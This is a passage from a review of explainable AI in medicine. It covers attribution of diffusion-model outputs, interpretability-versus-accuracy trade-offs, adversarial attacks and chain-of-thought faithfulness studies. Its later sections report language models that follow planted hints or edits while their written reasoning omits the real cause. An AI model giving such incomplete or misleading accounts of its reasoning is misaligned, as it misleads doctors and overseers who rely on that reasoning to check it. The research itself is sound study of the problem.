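Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested whether any single picture, person or artist makes a difference. They studied diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. They measured how far an output *y* moves when they leave out one artist *i* and keep everything else the same, including the prompt and the noise. The largest change that any one omission causes is the output's *counterfactual radius*:

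$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\ \text{distance}(y,\,y'_i)$$

A small radius means that no artist was individually necessary for the picture.

To avoid training a new model for every omission, Dai and Gifford built each generator from several smaller diffusion models and averaged their outputs. With four of these components, for example, each artist's pictures could go to two, with no two artists sharing the same pair. If Anna's pictures went to components 1 and 2, switching both off would remove all of her influence. Ben's pictures went to 1 and 3, so his influence would remain in component 3. Four components form six different pairs, enough for six artists. Twelve components, with each artist's pictures going to six of them, would be enough for 924.

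Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these composite generators on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, whether they measured the change in pixels or in what the picture showed. They call this *attribution decay*. The decay also appeared when they used text prompts, when they removed the same proportion of the data each time, and when every image went through training equally often.

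In one of their examples, a generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match in the training set was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works in the training set, the picture came out very different. In another, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing everything by Jones barely changed it. Looking for the most similar training picture therefore becomes a worse way to trace sources as the training set grows.

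The composite design could itself have diluted each artist's influence. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same decline between 256 and 1,024 images. This supports the method, but only on a very small scale. Only two of the 24 generators treated all of one artist's works as a unit, so the evidence about artists is limited. In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs did not change at all.

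Commercial generators can train on around a billion images, far more than any model in the study. Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to a single source is practically impossible for such models. The trend makes this plausible for most outputs, but earlier research found that even very large generators produce near copies of training pictures at a rate of about one in a million, and those can be traced.

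Dai and Gifford suspect that the cause is redundancy, since many training pictures contain the same useful features. Redundancy is a problem for their definition of influence. Suppose two illustrators have almost the same style, and a generator can produce a certain picture only if it was trained on the work of at least one of them. Removing either illustrator's work changes nothing, so neither counts as an influence, although removing both would make the picture impossible. Shapley values, which average over every combination, would give each illustrator half the credit. So even if no single artist was necessary, artists may together have contributed everything. Dai and Gifford do not rule out tracing outputs to larger groups.

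Proving infringement partly depends on showing that an output drew on a particular protected work, and Dai and Gifford write that unattributability seems to undermine that claim. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, by Yavuz (2026), Dai discusses whether a generator could imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without having seen any of Hockney's paintings. Dai calls the case speculative but thinks parodies and glimpses of the painting in other images might be enough. Dai also finds it ironic that, if training itself counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

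Artists can object to the copying that took place before training, whatever the output looks like. That complaint depends on records of what the company collected, so attribution decay does not weaken it. Paying artists for inclusion in a training set, individually or as a group, would also avoid having to calculate each artist's share of every generated picture.

Source tracing is more promising for small models. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* suggests that designers could build generators for glitchy or surreal pictures from smaller datasets, collected with the artists' consent. If attribution decay works as Dai and Gifford describe, their pictures should also be easier to trace.

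## Whether meeting the requirements costs performance

Rudin would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. How many systems this would exclude depends on how often interpretable models match black boxes in accuracy. They usually come close on tables of patient data, but this is harder with images and free text. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy, whether or not it is interpretable.

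### Tables of patient data

Additive models are readable and can learn curved relationships. Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction*, give the traditional view that readable models may be less accurate because they learn only straight-line relationships. This fairly describes logistic regression, but not additive models.

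In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) compared both types of readable model with a black box on 387,407 visits to an American emergency department. The models used information from the first two hours, without laboratory results, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The additive model was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a later version of the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The black box used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees.

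Such comparisons usually use the AUC, which here is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 77,481 visits by patients from later years, the EBM reached 0.817, the black box 0.821 and logistic regression 0.742. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black box would put about four more in the right order than the EBM. Part of the EBM's lead over logistic regression comes from curves like the one for pulse pressure, the difference between the upper and lower blood pressure readings. Very small and very large differences both raised the predicted risk, a pattern that a single weight cannot represent.

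The performance gap varies in other medical studies. Most compare logistic regression, a readable model, with XGBoost, a black box that uses gradient boosting. XGBoost had a small but statistically clear lead in *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital*. In *Association and discriminative value of insulin resistance surrogate markers for aortic stiffness*, the difference could have been due to chance, and the researchers chose logistic regression because they could interpret it. The gap was larger in *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Postpartum Depression*. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of Aboriginal perinatal mental health, an EBM outperformed every black box.

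| Prediction | Readable model (AUC) | Best black box (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Admission from the emergency department | EBM, 0.817 | Gradient boosting, 0.821 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression, 0.904 | XGBoost, 0.916 |
| Stiffness of the aorta | Logistic regression, 0.931 | XGBoost, 0.938 |
| Postpartum depression | Logistic regression, 0.788 | XGBoost, 0.849 |
| Perinatal mental health | EBM, 0.821 | Random forest, 0.795 |

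Even the gap for postpartum depression is weak evidence against readable models, because two other black-box models in that study, one of them closely related to XGBoost, scored slightly below logistic regression.

The performance gap between interpretable and black-box models is often small because a few measurements contain most of the predictive information. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, the triage level and vital signs alone gave an AUC of 0.805, and XGBoost added only 0.023.

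Results from larger comparisons vary more than these figures suggest. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) used 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, and reported an average AUC of 0.919 for the EBM, an additive model with many terms, and 0.917 for the best black box. More compact readable models were 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points behind. In that comparison, performance fell only when the model had to be short.

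The EBM did worse in Erickson, Purucker and colleagues' *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tables selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo rating. The tuned EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM, a tuned black box, scored 1532, so LightGBM should win about 80% of their comparisons. But an Elo rating reflects how often a model wins, not by how much, so a black box can win most of the time and still be only slightly better. On average, the best method for each table had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.900, 14.4% less error would mean an AUC of 0.914.

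Black boxes have improved since then. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Given a hospital's past cases and a new one, it can make a prediction for the new case without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that one such model, with 220 million parameters, has an Elo rating of 1866 on the same 51 tables, against 1404 for LightGBM. The developers' results do not include the EBM, but it was already behind LightGBM in 2025, so the best black boxes have probably pulled further ahead of it. Their lead is less secure when the test cases come from later dates or from groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. On test cases of this kind, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows but fell behind when larger tables were included.

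Additive models struggle most when many features interact, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. For example, if a drug is dangerous only for old patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug, no sum of one-feature and two-feature effects can fully represent the risk. One remedy is to let a feature's effect vary with the patient's other characteristics. A model of this kind in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) closed a median of 31% of the performance gap between simple additive models and XGBoost on classification tasks.

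Readable models can also take more work to build. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. For classification, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and a table's properties did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. A hospital that wants a readable model will therefore probably have to try several methods. Those that search for very short models also took much longer to train.

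### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin has an explanation for the small gaps. A dataset usually allows a great many different models with almost the same accuracy. Researchers call them the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If *L(f)* is the error of model *f*, and *f\** is the best model, the set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

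$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Rudin argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is often readable. This is plausible for much of medicine. When the records leave out most of what determines who dies of pneumonia, a complicated model cannot recover the missing information, so a simple one does about as well.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that complicated models trained on messy data lead to worse decisions in practice. Benchmarks capture only part of this effect because their data are fixed, so finding an error like the heart rates recorded as zero in Caruana's pneumonia data doesn't improve the score.

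Rudin's argument does not establish a general rule. Large sets of accurate models may often include one that a person can follow, but a set can contain millions of models without including one. Even if a good readable model exists, developers still have to find it. The size of the set also depends on how much difference in accuracy is allowed. In a test on 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so models with 85% and 86% accuracy look tied. If the difference is real, the less accurate model makes 10,000 more mistakes per million patients.

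### Images and free text

No short formula over individual pixels can recognise pneumonia, because the same shadow can appear in different places, sizes and shapes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* nevertheless claims that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. This claim is defensible only if "interpretable" includes partly opaque designs such as prototype networks.

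In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared a concept-based network with an ordinary one. The concept-based network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and it did no worse than the ordinary network, with a prediction error of 0.42 against 0.44. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was slightly less accurate, at about 80% against about 82%. But the method needs training images in which people have labelled the signs. It could not have explained how networks recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, because nobody knows which signs to label.

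A simple readable model can count words in free text, but the word "pneumonia" also appears in "no sign of pneumonia". Şakiroğlu and Çolak cite an earlier black box that predicted hospital admission with an AUC of at least 0.93, far above the 0.82 in their own study. It used keywords from doctors' notes, social and economic data, and pathology results, and its patients were different, so the gap doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring a readable model. An additive model could also have used the keywords as features.

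### Accuracy under attack

Robustness can conflict with accuracy even when the model does not need to be explainable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved this for a simple artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

In X-ray terms, the task has one strong feature, such as an obvious shadow, that matches the correct label with probability *p* = 0.95. It also has 10,000 weak features, such as faint differences in texture. Each averages 0.03 in ill patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, but varies so much (with a standard deviation of 1) that its sign is right only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

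Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction. This is tiny compared with its normal variation, but it makes the texture of an ill patient's film look like a healthy patient's. The strong feature would need a much larger change, so it stays as it was. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, then:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

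With *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier that is normally right 99% of the time is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The proof starts with the 5% of ordinary cases in which the strong feature is misleading. A classifier that makes mistakes in 1% of all cases can be wrong in at most a fifth of these, so in at least four-fifths of them it follows the weak features over the strong one. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look exactly like these, except that the strong feature is now right and the weak ones are wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19% of all cases. It cannot make up for this in the remaining 5%, because all the features in those cases point the wrong way after the attack, and a classifier that got them right would make extra mistakes on ordinary patients.

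A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. This protection lowers ordinary accuracy by four percentage points, which in this example is worthwhile once attackers alter more than about one case in 20. Few people have a reason to tamper with a chest X-ray, but a forger has an obvious reason to look for changes that fool a Van Gogh classifier.

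This may not hold for real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so it cannot turn one of these images into an image from another class. An accurate and robust classifier for these images must therefore exist, and Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for failing to find it.

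However, a gap between the images in a collection does not guarantee a gap between all possible images. In the artificial task, two random cases would almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features. That is far more than the attack's 0.06, yet the theorem still holds.

Later work suggests that a shortage of data causes part of the conflict. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that training against attacks can reduce ordinary accuracy even when a perfect model exists, and that extra unlabelled data can improve both accuracy and robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used more data and computing power to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with about 94% on unaltered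 images. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also reach only about 90%, partly because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

For less targeted changes to tables, the more accurate model can also be the more robust one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on clean data and on eight altered versions. TabPFN had the higher average score on all nine, although one difference was within the margin of error. It scored 0.854 on clean data, against 0.828 for XGBoost, but fell to 0.756 on the worst altered version.

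Robustness can help with explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found that saliency maps of networks trained to withstand attacks followed the visible outlines of objects more closely than saliency maps of ordinary networks did.

### Openness against security, privacy and trade secrets

An attacker can use the calculation behind a saliency map to find which pixels to change to fool the model. Publishing a model's parameters lets anyone do this. Keeping them secret offers limited protection, because an attacker who can submit enough images can train a copy of the model and practise the attack on it.

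Explanations can also leak information about patients. Cinà and colleagues warn that someone could use them to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, finding that a patient's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. A prototype network's explanations show users parts of real patients' films.

Having to reveal trade secrets is a problem for companies more than for patients. A competitor can copy a published additive model in a few hours. Prior Labs released the parameters of its main model but offers its most accurate version only through an online service. Regulators or auditors with confidential access could inspect such a system without making it public, though the doctors who use it would learn little about it.

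### What people choose when told there is a trade-off

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and a criminal justice case that turned on the risk of reoffending. For each use they chose between three systems:

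| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. For job applicants and offenders, they thought an explanation could help people do better in future, and they worried more about biased data. Some jurors voted for the unexplained system even though they valued explanations. Thirteen of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for a kidney patient to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one.

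One juror compared the kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. The comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney but leaves out those who are passed over, who have more reason to ask why.

The contrast between medicine and the other uses may partly reflect how the organisers ran the juries. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The organisers also chose accuracy levels that gave jurors a clear choice, whether or not real systems perform at those levels.

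Surveys often find more support for explanations. van der Veer and colleagues mention one in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. About 70% preferred explainable AI and about 73% wanted a physician to lead the decision, even if accuracy was slightly lower. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 people in Denmark for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A physician's final responsibility for treatment made up 47% of the weight in people's choices, and an explanation made up 27%.

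These results are compatible with the juries' votes, because someone can reasonably accept a slightly less accurate system to get an explanation and still refuse one that is worse than a human expert. The two emergency department models differ by 0.004 in AUC, so choosing between them is much more like the choice in the patient survey than the one the jurors faced.

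## Whether explanations report what the system did

The patients who preferred explainable AI presumably expected an explanation of how the system had actually reached its answer. Nobody can confirm that an explanation does this just by reading it, because an invented account can be as clear and medically sound as a true one. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model, the input or the explanation and checking what else changes. If a saliency map stays the same after researchers randomize the network's learned weights, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. If a language model's reasoning text led to its answer, changing the text should at least sometimes change the answer.

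### Saliency maps of wrecked networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from last to first, and drew a new saliency map at each stage. By the end, each network had lost everything it had learned, so any map that described its calculation should have changed completely.

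Maps based on the plain gradient changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that matter most in the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient back through the network and discards negative values, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of damage to the network, because the outline came from the photograph, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network, produced very similar pictures.

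In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new images. If an explanation stayed the same when a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant after training on shuffled labels. A radiologist who judged a similar map of a scan by eye might well accept it.

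*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. The experiment used constructed pictures that contained both a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another learned to name the digit. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each network and passed the modified test, so the 2018 failures do not prove that the method is always useless.

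Developers now often run the randomisation test on new methods. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. This is an improvement on guided backpropagation, but the test is easy to pass, because even a method that turned the weights into meaningless images would pass it.

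Another approach compares the maps with outlines that radiologists draw around signs of disease. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022 and found that all seven methods they tried located disease less accurately than a radiologist did. This comparison matters to a doctor who wants to know where to look, but it does not measure faithfulness. If a network relies on the word "portable" printed in the corner of a film, a faithful map will mark the corner and score badly against the radiologist's outline.

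### Removing clues and adding hints

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested the written explanations of three commercial language models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Blacking out a quotation changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time.

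Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often reached their answers in some other way and wrote the steps as a justification. But one of their examples shows how the test can mislead. A six-month-old boy has repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The model's first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers blacked out those words. But the next sentence of the question still said that the boy had been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model still had that information.

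Even a clue that appears only once may not be essential. A doctor who recognised the syndrome from three signs would probably still recognise it from two, but that would not mean the doctor had ignored the third. The models also answered each question from scratch, so they could solve the altered question by a new route. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) similarly object in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that overlaps with what remains.

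Removing steps made more answers wrong than right, although Afolabi and colleagues report the opposite. Their result would be odd if the steps mattered, but it comes from comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT, removals turned 5% of the 92 right answers wrong and 31% of the eight wrong answers right, which is about 4.6 answers harmed and 2.5 improved. The other two models show the same pattern, and the accuracy of all three fell.

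The evidence from hints is stronger. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the suggested answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Without hints, the models had been right about 90% of the time, so the hint clearly caused most of these answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasoning, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its reasoning mentioned it.

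The researchers found mentions by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. They also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. The audit did not examine the much longer working text that models like these can write before they answer, which their makers mostly hide from users. Still, a doctor sees the short explanation, and in these cases it left out the main reason for the answer.

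Earlier models tended to drift towards option B if B had been the right answer in every example they saw. These three models showed little of this bias, choosing B in only 1% or 2% of cases when it was wrong. Findings about the faithfulness of one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Rewriting the question

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit of 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions. They collected about 364,000 answers, most of them after altering either the question or the model's reasoning.

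One question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and offers acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, which affects people who have lived at high altitude for years. The model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment for the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

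Xu and colleagues counted how often this happened when they changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or swapped a word for severity. For each edit, they checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. The results cover 10,615 edits and 11 models:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
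| Reasoning did not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers emphasise the 72.9%, which they call the *chain-decoupling rate*. They first measured it by searching for the new word, but this often counted unrelated words as a response to the edit. When they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning accounted for the change, the rate was 74.3%.

But many of the omissions counted in the 72.9% may be harmless. Two doctors checked 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer was usually right. If a patient's age makes no difference to the choice of drug, a good explanation does not have to mention it. The mountain sickness example is worse because the reasoning describes the wrong illness, but the 72.9% includes both kinds of omission. The doctors also considered some of the altered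 questions medically invalid, 27% according to one and 6% according to the other.

The 16.6% of cases where the answer changed but the reasoning did not reflect the edit are more troubling. The reasoning reflected only about 15% of all the edits that changed an answer. The medical content of these edits may not have caused the changes, because any change of wording can easily alter a small model's answer. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the question, such as that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day, changed between 17% and 72% of answers, depending on the model.

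Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning itself. They cut it short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and then let the model continue to an answer. Accuracy hardly changed, by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. The model still had the question, though, so it could solve it again.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Mistral-7B gave a different answer 30% of the time when the researchers cut its reasoning short, even though its average accuracy rose slightly across the alterations. Inserting an irrelevant sentence changed 15% of its answers, so about half of the effect may be general instability. The rest suggests that the reasoning did influence some answers, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse.

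In a third test, nine of the models answered without writing any reasoning. Answering directly was more accurate by a median of 0.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that most of them did not need written reasoning for these questions. The questions are public, so some models may have seen the answers during training.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. They note that this is a weaker criticism than unfaithfulness. Decorative reasoning could still describe the relevant medicine correctly and help a doctor check the answer.

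Most of the 14 models are also small or old. The 11 in the table have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are commercial, but the researchers had not stored these models' reasoning and could not calculate an equivalent of the 72.9% figure for them. One of the two models trained specifically to reason, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had a rate of 51%, and the other had 80%. The audit therefore gives little indication of the rate for the strongest current models.

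### Edits that have only one right answer

An unchanged answer is easier to interpret when the edit should definitely have changed it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *Breaking the Chain*. In one, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth a fixed number of points, and then gives the total. If the researchers change an item worth two points from true to false, the total should fall by two.

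The study tested 12 models on four tasks, none of them medical. On the chemistry task, the total from one of the larger models, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, matched the model's own checklist 85% of the time. It matched both before and after the checklist was edited 75% of the time. On another task, the model traces a computer program step by step and then predicts the output. Its prediction matched its trace 66% of the time, and matched both before and after the trace was edited 24% of the time. The model could probably work out the output directly from the program, so it had less need of the edited trace.

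Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. The corrections were probably harder to follow because they involved cases the model had already got wrong, but those are the cases in which a doctor would want to step in. If a doctor corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist, the diagnosis may not change.

Firmer instructions to use the checklist helped only a little, while training the models to follow edits helped substantially. The problem also largely disappeared when the model had to pass the checklist to a separate program that calculated the result. Concept-based networks have a similar safeguard because they calculate the diagnosis from the listed findings alone, whereas a language model that can still see the original case is not restricted to those findings.

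### The dispute over omitted reasons

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the conclusion. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
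- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint.
- **Completeness.** The text includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model's own reasoning can be flawed. The second statement makes more sense, since a faithful account of a bad diagnosis should show the flawed reasoning behind it.

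One paper argues that many researchers overlook the possibility that a model's chain of thought misreports how it reached its answer. The paper used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found 217 whose methods or safety arguments depend on the reasoning being faithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may differ from what it did. One proposed reason is that the model does many calculations in parallel, while text can present only one line of argument. For example, researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computations found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using a learned shortcut for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

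In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava replied to an earlier version of this paper from the same year. They accept that models often fail to mention hints. In their tests on three small models, the reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched to a hinted option. But they think it is wrong to call all such reasoning unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated calculation has to leave things out, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete.

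To support this, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the chance stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava see the almost 90% result as evidence that the first model could report the hint and often just left it out. However, a model that mentions a hint only 13% of the time would also reach 89% over 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶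 is about 0.89, and a doctor normally reads only one explanation.

Their best argument separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model chooses the hinted option. The "old" reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the "new" reasoning is what it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it:

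$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint, old reasoning}) - p(\text{no hint, old reasoning})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint, new reasoning}) - p(\text{no hint, old reasoning})$$

Suppose the model chooses the hinted option 10% of the time without a hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 25 percentage points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it to 30%, the indirect effect is 20 points. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on every task. The reasoning therefore passed on part of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards.

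This is a good reply to the claim that the text never matters, but it does not help a doctor much. Suppose a language model reads a referral letter that says "probably viral" and reaches the same diagnosis. Its reasoning discusses the mild fever and the clear lungs but does not mention the letter. That reasoning may well have contributed to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava would say. But the doctor will think that two independent opinions agree, when the model's is largely a copy of the letter's. By Barez and colleagues' standard, the explanation is incomplete because it omits the letter's influence, which is what the doctor most needed to know.

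In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount dangerous. They also see weaknesses in tests that delete or rewrite reasoning steps. The answer may stay the same only because the model had another way to reach it, or may change because the edited text was so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved unpredictably. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which covers medical models that read both images and text, adds that earlier tests of this kind did not control for deference, the tendency of a model to go along with whatever text it receives.

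The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all reasoning text is faithful, and they recommend combining several tests. Barez and colleagues still want people to use reasoning text for communication and for monitoring models. They also discuss the view that a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems, which would make the text part of the calculation. Faithful explanations are therefore less likely on exam questions that models answer equally well without any reasoning.

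Barez and colleagues respond to the common objection that people rationalise too. They argue that others can question a person, and that developers can train a model, even by accident, to keep its real reasons out of the text. This is a reason to check models more strictly.

For now, a doctor can treat the reasoning as an argument and check its facts against the patient's record, but should not assume that it lists what influenced the answer. Reading the reasoning for one patient may not help much with the next, since *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reason inconsistently about clinically similar cases. Harder tasks that might depend on written reasoning, such as piecing together a diagnosis from years of notes, remain largely untested. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to see whether they mattered. That study, by Afolabi and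 colleagues, used multiple-choice questions.

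## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model doesn't determine whether it helps a doctor. Researchers therefore have to test on clinicians whether explanations lead to better decisions, and the results so far conflict.

### Why trust is a poor measure

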